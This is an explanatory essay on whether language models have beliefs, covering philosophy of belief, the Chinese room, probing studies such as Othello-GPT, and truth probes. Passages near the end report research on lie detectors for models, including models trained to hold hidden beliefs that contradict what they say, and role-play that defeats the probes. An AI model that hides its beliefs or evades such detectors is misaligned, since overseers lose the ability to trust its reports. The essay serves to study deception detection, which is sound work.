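# Whether a language model can have beliefs: the body, needs and the freedom to doubt

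## The basic concepts of belief and of language models

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. When a user asks for the capital of France, the program answers "Paris", but philosophers disagree about whether it believes that Paris is the capital. Some think that the right inner states, or the right pattern of behaviour, would be enough for belief. Others think that a believer must also have something these programs lack, for instance a body or needs of its own.

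Whether a language model can have beliefs matters in practice because people explain and predict one another's actions by their beliefs and desires, and researchers would like to do the same with AI systems. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

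In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set out a short argument that the model believes Paris is the capital of France. The model knows that Paris is the capital, and whoever knows something also believes it. They find this argument too simple. A person can learn about the world from a dictionary, but it is doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow does not know this. A model might likewise store the fact about Paris in a form that people can use, without believing it.

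### Belief and its neighbours

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be true. The word doesn't imply faith or hesitation here, although "I believe that..." often does in everyday English. People believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk, though they seldom think about either.

What a person believes is the content of the belief. Philosophers usually take contents to be propositions, the things that sentences express: "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. A proposition has truth conditions, meaning the way the world has to be for it to be true. The belief about Paris is true if Paris is the capital of France and false if it is not. (Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", which has nothing special to do with intending.)

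A person can take different attitudes to the same content. A farmer may believe, hope or fear that it will rain. For Chalmers, this is why researchers learn too little from a list of the concepts active inside an AI system. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the content could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew the full proposition, they would not know whether the system had it as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

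Supposing and imagining are the attitudes that people most easily confuse with belief, but they can be false without being mistaken. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. Nothing is wrong with the imagining if it is false, but the corresponding belief would be defective, even if it made the person more confident in the kitchen. Similarly, a fan can suppose that it is raining to work out that the match would then be off, without believing that it is raining.

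This distinction matters for language models because a sentence in their output may be closer to an actor's line than to a sincere statement, and the words alone will not always show which it is. A user can ask for a story in which Lyon is the capital of France, and the model will write one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a paper on the problems of testing whether a model is deceiving someone, notes that models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

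Knowledge requires more than belief. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief, and although Edmund Gettier criticised that analysis in 1963, most philosophers still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false, and people often have false ones. So a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia does not know what the capital is, but the error is not evidence that it lacks beliefs.

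Assertion is an act, while belief is a state. A liar asserts what she does not believe, and a Muscovite in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong without daring to assert it. Yet the two are closely connected, as the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without people noticing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Someone who asserts it presents herself as believing that it is raining, then denies believing it. Someone who merely reads the words aloud does not present herself as believing anything, so her saying them is not odd.

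Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models grasp this. They built sentences like Moore's from 200 propositions and asked the models whether what an imaginary speaker, Robin, said made sense. Overall, the models ranked the sentences as people do, with ordinary sentences first, then Moore's, then flat contradictions. In a second version, Robin read the first half of the sentence from a school worksheet and added the second half as her own comment. This raised acceptance of Moore's sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned step by step first, and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

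A further test gave reason to doubt that this reflects an understanding of speakers. Zheng and colleagues asked the models which sentences a speaker could use in a given state of mind and, separately, which states of mind a speaker might be in when she used a given sentence. The models' answers to the two questions were inconsistent, whereas a listener who reasons about speakers should give consistent ones. Some of the models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. Since a model can evidently get the rules linking assertion to belief largely right from what it has read about them, its doing so doesn't settle whether its own "Paris" expresses a belief.

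People keep their beliefs when they are not conscious. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This does not show that a being that was never conscious could have beliefs, and some philosophers think belief depends on consciousness. Declan Smithies, for example, argues that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or to be disposed to feel it. Many others treat whether something is conscious and whether it has beliefs as separate questions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an emerging consensus that current models are unlikely to be conscious, but wide disagreement about whether they have beliefs.

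### Standing belief, occurrent belief and credence

The sleeper's belief about Paris is a standing belief, one that a person holds without having it in mind. When she wakes and a child asks her about France, the belief becomes occurrent, which means it is active in her thinking. At any given moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing. A person also has tacit beliefs, which she may never have considered but could derive at once from what she already thinks. Someone who believes that there are eight planets tacitly believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.

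Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A common way to measure a credence is with a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. If someone has credence *c* that the restaurant is open, the ticket's expected value for her is *c* × $1 + (1 − *c*) × $0 = *c* dollars, so she should pay at most *c* dollars for it. If she thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, then *c* = 3(1 − *c*), so her credence is 0.75 and she should pay at most 75 cents.

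A person can believe one claim but not another in which she has higher credence. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose, yet many people feel that she doesn't quite believe it, since she regards the draw as open. She may flatly believe that her son is at school with a much lower credence. Philosophers still dispute whether either attitude is more basic than the other.

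### Three accounts of belief

According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner state with that content that plays the right causal role. The state must be available for reasoning and planning, not merely stored. On this view, whether a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France depends on its inner states.

On the dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and react as if it were true. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France will say "Paris" when asked for the capital, be surprised by a map that marks Lyon instead, and go to Paris to see the seat of government. Internal workings matter on this account only because they support these dispositions.

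Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson made prominent, is the view that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour when an observer treats it as rational. On this view, a system has the belief about Paris if crediting it with that belief is the simplest good way to predict its answers and actions. Sometimes two sets of beliefs will predict equally well, and Dennett and Davidson hold that there may then be no fact about which set the system has.

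### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenₙ | token₁, token₂, ..., tokenₙ₋₁)

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses the example of the input "The cat sat on the", for which the model gives some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and these lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's list, so the list for "sat" may come to encode that a cat did the sitting. The model computes its probabilities from the final list.

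A language model's weights are the numbers that training has fixed. They determine how each layer transforms its input, and every copy of the model shares them. The activations are temporary values that the model computes from the weights while it processes a particular text. That text, including the user's question and everything earlier in the conversation, is the context. An instance is a model running on one context, so thousands of instances with the same weights can process different conversations at once.

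Chalmers applies the older distinction to neural networks, placing standing attitudes, if a network has any, in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. This is a helpful first picture, but a conversation can complicate it. If a user writes "for the rest of this chat, assume that the capital has moved to Lyon", the model's answers change although its weights do not. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the apparent beliefs of models depend on context far more than those of people or animals do. This also makes it less obvious who the believer would be. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user deals with a virtual entity bound to one thread of conversation, rather than with the abstract model or a piece of hardware, and he credits that entity with "quasi-beliefs".

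To produce text, the system usually picks the next token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Because sampling is random, asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

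Token probabilities attach to wordings, so they can't simply be read as credences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's reply to the question about France starts with "Paris" with probability 0.6, "The" (as in "The capital is Paris") with probability 0.3, and "It" (as in "It's Paris") with probability 0.1. All these replies give the same answer, so it would be a mistake to say that the model is only 60% sure. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street, who have studied how to measure credence in models, find it an intractable problem to get from token probabilities to credences in propositions.

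Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives text, often trillions of words, and has to predict each next token. Given "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", it should give a high probability to "way". The loss measures how poorly the model predicts. For a single token, it is typically the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

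The result is a base model. It continues text plausibly, but it may follow a question with more questions, as though it were extending a quiz. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train it further on sample conversations, and then on ratings of its replies by people or other models, shifting its weights towards replies that score well. Raters can reward truthfulness as well as politeness or brevity. Hofweber and colleagues think this could give beliefs to a model that lacked them, so it matters whether a claim about "language models" concerns base models or post-trained ones.

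### What the systems of 2026 add

Several well-known objections to attributing beliefs to language models were about text-only systems. Such a model had processed the words "rainbow" and "hammer" many times but had never seen a rainbow or handled a hammer. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) arranges systems in a series and thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step. The first is the bare model, which only maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program. The second is a chatbot, which takes turns in a conversation. Next are systems that also take in images, then systems that can retrieve web pages or run computer code, and finally systems that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world.

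By 2026 ordinary commercial systems have many of these capabilities. They accept photographs as well as text. Many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which developers train them to do in post-training. Millière and Buckner caution that the content of such a chain can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. With tools, a system can look up the capital of a country instead of relying on what its weights encode.

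Memory usually means that the software around the model saves notes and puts them back into the context later. A note that the user has moved to Lyon can then shape answers weeks afterwards without any change to the weights, so something like a standing belief can be stored outside the weights as well as in them. Long tasks combine these additions. A system repairing software may run a test, read the error message, change the code and run the test again, so what it finds at one step alters what it does next. Someone applying the dispositional account or interpretationism then has much more behaviour to consider than a one-word answer. How much this behaviour proves is an open question. Goldstein and Levinstein judge that models represent the world internally, but find suggestive but not decisive evidence that models have stable enough dispositions to act.

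### Further conditions on belief

Older discussions tended to attribute beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on strongly dispositional views. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that language models might count as believers on a wider range of theories if their inner representations are rich enough. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that a believer needs something more.

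The most familiar proposal is that belief requires a body. Shanahan imagines asking a simple chatbot whether a pot across the room is full of water. The chatbot cannot walk over, look in and report back, and he thinks talk of belief properly applies in situations of that sort. Another proposal is that belief requires needs, which are conditions a system must maintain to keep existing or functioning as what it is. An animal may die if it is wrong about where the water is, but a chatbot keeps running after it gets a capital city wrong.

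Other proposals require a believer to have some control over its own opinions. Grace Helton and Carolina Flores argue that believing entails the capacity to update one's beliefs rationally, so a state that no evidence could change would not be a belief. A more demanding proposal is that a believer must be free to doubt, meaning that it can withhold assent from a claim rather than being made to accept it by the way it is built. Some would also require a believer to have its own objectives, which is a problem for a language model because its developers chose what its training would reward and its users mostly choose its tasks.

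## What makes an inner state about the world

Before asking whether a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France, a sceptic may ask whether anything inside the model is about Paris. Most physical things, such as stones, are not about anything. A number in a computer's memory doesn't seem to be about anything either until someone decides what it stands for.

A state that is about something can also be wrong about it. Someone who sees a cleverly painted mule and thinks "zebra" has a false thought, which philosophers call a misrepresentation. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be mistaken. If a machine fills a theatre with smoke and nothing is burning, the mistake is made by anyone who concludes there is a fire. Misrepresentation is hard for theories of aboutness to explain. Zebras and painted mules both cause the thought, so a theory has to explain why it is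 a false thought about zebras rather than a true thought about things that look like zebras.

### Searle's Chinese room

A road sign that reads "Lyon" is about Lyon only because people use such signs that way. Its intentionality, or aboutness, is derived from its makers and users. A driver's belief that Lyon lies ahead doesn't seem to depend on anyone's interpretation, so philosophers call its intentionality original. The philosopher John Searle held that computers have only derived intentionality, because their symbols have meaning only for programmers and users, not for the machine.

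In his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes, which are excellent answers. Like a computer running a program, he manipulates symbols according to their shape, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine, but he thinks the brain has causal powers that a program alone lacks.

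Many critics answer that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the critics' answer, known as the systems reply, think that this begs the question. If a second set of mental states could exist in the man's head without his knowing, his sincere "I don't understand" would be evidence only about the first set.

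Others would put the room inside a robot, with cameras that supply its input and limbs that carry out its output. Searle answered that the man would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. This exchange anticipates the dispute over symbol grounding and the comparison of a language model to an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. Other critics supposed that the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man working a network of water pipes with the same pattern of connections, and claimed that there would still be no understanding. Some critics also argued that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should treat the room the same way. Searle thought this confused how we know that someone understands with what understanding is.

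Language models fit the thought experiment in one respect. A patient man with enough paper could do all of a model's arithmetic by hand, and he would learn no Chinese by doing so. But nobody wrote the model's rulebook. Training set the weights, and its developers generally cannot say what a given pattern of activations stands for without running experiments to find out. It is therefore unclear from whom the inner states would be borrowing their meaning. The best candidates are perhaps the people who wrote the training text. (Daniel Dennett doubted that even human beings have original intentionality in Searle's sense, since natural selection designed them.)

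### What theories of representation require

The Chinese room argument relies on an intuition about a case and leaves open what would make an inner state be about the world. Several theories offer physical explanations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models' activations, as opposed to the text the models produce, meet the conditions of each theory.

On informational theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about it. Fred Dretske's version is strict. A state *s* carries the information that *p* only if, given suitable background conditions,

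P(*p* | *s*) = 1

On this definition, a state can't carry the information that there is a zebra when there is only a mule. Dretske allowed for error by basing what a state represents on the information it carried while the system was learning. Weaker versions of the definition require only that the state make *p* more probable.

Researchers test whether a model's activations carry information by using probes, small classifiers that receive the activations but not the text that produced them. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, for example, gave Llama-2 models the names of places and events, and found that a linear probe could recover where the places are and when the events happened. Models easily satisfy the weaker informational theories, but so do thermometers, since their readings carry information about temperature.

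Jerry Fodor also required that a representation affect what the system does, and that it do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. To test the first condition, researchers edit activations. Given "I ate these", a model should assign "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing its representation from plural to singular reverses this, the model was using that representation. Other researchers have traced chains of steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When it wrote verse, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line that ended in that word. To answer some factual questions, it combined facts that it held separately.

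The evidence that models follow ordinary patterns of reasoning is weaker. Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick told GPT-4 stories about makeshift objects and asked whether each was, for instance, a mop. GPT-4's answers, like people's, depended more on what the object was like and how someone used it than on why someone had made it. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude that GPT-4 builds a causal model of such objects, since they studied only its answers.

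Structural theories compare representations to maps. The distances between marks on a map mirror the distances between towns, and on these theories the relations among inner states must likewise mirror the relations among the things they represent. Roma Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked it to name the direction in which the 1 lay. After examples that used only north and east, it could also answer for south and west. It adapted when they rotated the whole scheme, so it can't merely have been repeating familiar associations from text. Adam Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The geometry of the models' activations matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states, which is a promising result for anyone looking for something like credences. But structure alone doesn't settle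 what a state is about, because an unlabelled map of one town would fit any other town with the same layout.

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, explain what an inner state is about by its function. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection preserved it because it helped toads catch flies. If the state occurs when nothing is moving, it has failed to do what it was selected to do, so the toad misrepresents its surroundings. Goldstein and Levinstein compare natural selection with training, which keeps changes to the weights that reduce the loss. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and weight changes are not, since both processes let us distinguish normal from abnormal functioning.

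A critic could object that training selects for predicting words, so the states it produces are about words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model might represent the world in order to predict text. Similarly, natural selection favours reproduction, but a toad's visual states are about what is in front of it. Whether models do represent the world for this purpose is an empirical question.

Goldstein and Levinstein concede that several results count against their view. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models could do well on standard tests while having an incoherent inner map of a city. Models that have learned that A is B have also failed to recognise that B is A, a failure known as the "reversal curse". Models of GPT-4o's generation failed simple variants of the Cheryl's birthday puzzle, which requires reasoning about what other people know. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that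 in such cases the representations exist but are very complex and sensitive to context. They also allow that systems can meet the conditions to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them slightly.

This defence may show that a state can be a representation even if it helps in one phrasing and disappears in another, but such a state is a poor candidate for a belief. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France does not need to learn separately that the capital of France is Paris.

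### Othello-GPT

Language is too messy for researchers to know exactly what a model ought to represent. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, therefore trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

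The researchers trained their model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The training data didn't include the rules or any mention of a board.

After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%. So Othello-GPT had learned something general, though this might have been a set of rules about sequences of moves, with no representation of the board.

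Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong 1.7% of the time. On an untrained copy of the network, the same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time, so training had made information about the board much easier to extract.

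The poor result for linear probes depended on the labels the researchers chose. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), probed for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With these labels, linear probes had an error rate below 10%. A probe may therefore fail only because its labels don't match the categories the model uses.

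Even an accurate probe might read information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations during a game. Suppose that the probes show a white disc on square E6. The researchers nudged the activations, *x*, in small steps until the probe for E6 showed black:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′) / ∂*x*

Here *B*′ is the altered board, *L* measures how far the probe's output *p*(*x*) is from it, and α sets the size of each step. Later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated the edit in each of them. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the moves legal on the altered board.

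Over 1,000 test positions, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, the average would have been 2.68. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The model therefore chose its moves partly on the basis of the activations that the probes read.

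The editing also produces a clear case of misrepresentation, much closer to the painted mule than to smoke in a theatre. The list of moves stays the same, so E6 is still white in the actual game, but the model now represents it as black. The moves it predicts are wrong in just the way one would expect from that error.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. On the full set of random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for one move ahead and between 2.8% and 6.2% for two consecutive moves. They also worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations, so they looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's. The board features matched closely, which Yuan and Søgaard consider stronger evidence than the original probes. But all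 the models learned from the same games, so some of the agreement might come from patterns in the lists of moves.

Some of Othello-GPT's skill seems to come from a collection of rules of thumb, which it uses alongside its representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello is a bit like a language, with rules that make some moves grammatical and others not. Tracking such a game falls far short of understanding physical objects. Still, the experiment refutes the claim that a system trained only to predict the next token cannot represent anything beyond the tokens.

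### Four standards for belief

A model can represent a claim without believing it, since it has to represent "The capital of France is Lyon" even to deny it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for an inner representation of truth, which is some way the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and then uses the tag to work out its output. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work well on it. For instance, economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot collect the money and may not care about it.

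Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that such a representation should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

By accuracy, they mean that the representation should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know. Beliefs are supposed to explain why models succeed, and mostly false ones would not. A method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, produced a probe that fails this standard. CCS uses pairs of sentences, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", without saying which is true. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probe's outputs for the plain and the negated sentence, training reduces

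[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every claim. It also pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's confidence, so they cannot be read as credences. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

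Burns and colleagues reported that CCS was over 80% accurate on many datasets. But in earlier work that they summarise in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on the model LLaMA 30b and found that the probes had a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. A probe that output 0 for every sentence containing "not" and 1 for every other sentence would have a loss of zero, whether or not the sentences were true.

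Coherence requires the representation to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks a claim as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same label. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 probes fail this standard. Azaria and Mitchell had 6,084 statements on six topics, labelled true or false. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance, which suggests that they often gave a sentence and its negation the same label. Accuracy remained poor even when the training data included 550 negated statements about companies.

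Herrmann and Levinstein think that more varied training data would help with negation but leave a deeper problem. Researchers can train a truth probe only on sentences whose truth is settled, and such sentences are usually also widely believed and easy to check online. The probe might have learned to detect one of these other properties instead of truth. It would still look perfect in tests, but it would mislead researchers about disputed claims, where they most want to know a model's view.

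Uniformity requires that truth look the same inside the model whatever the subject, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or plants. Samuel Marks and Tegmark found a failure even within one subject. The direction in activation space that separated true from false statements about cities was different for positive and negated sentences, so a probe fitted to one kind could not be relied on for the other. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that makes sense of this. Bürger and colleagues found one direction, *g*, that tracks truth in general, and another, *q*, that reverses when the sentence is negated. In simplified form, a statement's truth shifts the activations by

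τ*g* + τπ*q*

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on positive sentences learns the direction *g* + *q*. If *g* and *q* are at right angles, its score for a negated sentence is τ(|*g*|² − |*q*|²). Whenever *q* is longer than *g*, this has the wrong sign, and the probe does worse than chance. On this explanation, the early probes failed because they mixed two signals, and the model may have been tracking truth all along.

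Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output, as a believer relies on beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk. Researchers edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the representation. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that would fail to show use. Suppose Othello-GPT's activations recorded only the list of moves, and the probe had learned the rules of Othello during its own training. The probe could then work out the board perfectly, but the model would have no representation of the board to use. A truth probe could similarly supply facts it had learned from its labelled examples.

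A model may not use the information that a probe accurately reads from its layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that used the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B to sort unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy. In later layers, the information either disappeared or took a form that a linear probe could not read. So a model that gives a wrong answer may have represented the truth in an earlier layer. But if the signal is gone by the last layer, further experiments are needed to show whether it contributed to the answer.

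### Newer probes and the case for behaviour

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to, and attention heads are the separate units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. They also steered the models by pushing activations along the directions that the probes found.

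Large models did well on accuracy. Steering reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, and the results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play a basic causal role.

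This is the best evidence so far that one kind of inner state can partly meet all four standards. It is weakest on coherence, as the earlier probes were, and coherence is what separates a view of the world from a collection of reactions to sentences. The result for uniformity also depends on how varied the training data is, because a probe trained on many subjects faces an easier test than one that must generalise from cities to arithmetic.

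Role-play also makes it harder to tell what a probe is detecting. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same instructions. If a probe's reading follows the character, the probe may be detecting what the model is pretending to believe.

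In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Two detectors that used activations and one that used token probabilities had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. All three did much worse on these 13 models. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs, which partly explains its success. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

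Friedman and Duede think that better probes of the same kind would not solve the problem. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept her client's alibi throughout a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says, applies to many topics and has to be fairly consistent, so a state of this kind could pass much the same tests as a belief. The difference is that she stops accepting the alibi when she leaves the courtroom, whereas a belief normally stays the same across settings and changes in response to evidence.

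A probe trained on isolated sentences with true or false labels gives no information about this variation. Friedman and Duede therefore propose starting with behaviour, by varying the kind of request, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the practical stakes, and observing what a model does. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics of an excessive focus on neural circuits argued that nobody could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Researchers have to see birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute.

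The argument is strong against treating a successful probe as proof of belief, but weaker against inner evidence in general, which Friedman and Duede accept has a place. Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to what the lawyer believes while she is in the courtroom, and a model playing a character may never leave the role. Researchers could take probe readings while varying the setting, to see whether the inner mark of truth stays fixed when only the stakes change. Friedman and Duede note that designing data for such a test would be a research project in itself.

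## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Friedman and Duede's advice to start with behaviour has a long history. David Hume thought a belief was an especially vivid idea, which made believing a conscious state. In 1859 the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain tied belief to the will instead, writing that "belief has no meaning except in reference to our actions". The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce learned of Bain's view in a discussion club. He thought pragmatism, the philosophy he helped to found, was little more than a consequence of it, as Engel recounts in *Belief as a Disposition to Act* (2005).

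For Peirce, a belief was a habit, mostly unconscious, and a habit concerns what a person would do as well as what she has done. Someone who believes that fire is dangerous may never see a house burn, but if she imagines flames bursting out beside her, she also imagines jumping back. Peirce described belief in a proposition as a habit of acting in ways that produce the desired results only if the proposition is true. (The word "desired" raises the question of whether a system without needs could have such habits at all.)

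Gilbert Ryle gave the idea its best-known form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, agree with others who say so and draw conclusions from it. She will also skate warily, shudder, warn other skaters and picture possible accidents.

Ryle's readers usually took him to be reducing talk about the mind to talk about outward behaviour, and critics responded with cases in which someone has a mental state without the expected behaviour. Roderick Chisholm pointed out that a man who believes his aunt's train is about to arrive will go to the station only if he wants to meet her and has some idea how to get there. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but almost never show it. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them.

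### Schwitzgebel's profile of a belief

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, answers these critics by including dispositions to think and feel as well as to behave. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. He has behavioural dispositions to say so, to go to the fridge when he wants a beer and to offer one to a thirsty guest. He also has cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. And he has dispositions to feel certain things, which Schwitzgebel calls phenomenal, such as surprise if he opened the fridge and found no beer.

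Together these make up a profile, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with the belief. Some are more central than others. Someone believes that there is beer in the fridge if they match the profile closely enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The weather watchers count as believers because they have the right thoughts and feelings. Chisholm's point isn't an objection to this account either, because Schwitzgebel isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states.

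Real believers often don't act as the profile predicts. Joe may be too stingy to offer his beer, or a bomb might go off if he speaks. Schwitzgebel excuses such failures because they occur only in special circumstances. If someone removed the bomb, Joe would talk about his beer again. But if he denies having any, and is neither lying nor confused about the question, we would naturally conclude that he doesn't know it is there. Schwitzgebel admits that no rule separates good excuses from bad ones. He thinks the same is true of many useful generalisations, such as the claim that rivers erode the outside bank of a bend, which doesn't hold when the river is frozen.

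### In-between believing

Some people match only part of a belief's profile and have no good excuse for failing to match the rest. Schwitzgebel's Ellen studied Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in *-a* are feminine, yet she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when it refers to a man. It is natural to say that she believes the rule if someone wants to know which side she would take in a debate about grammar, but not if they want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation.

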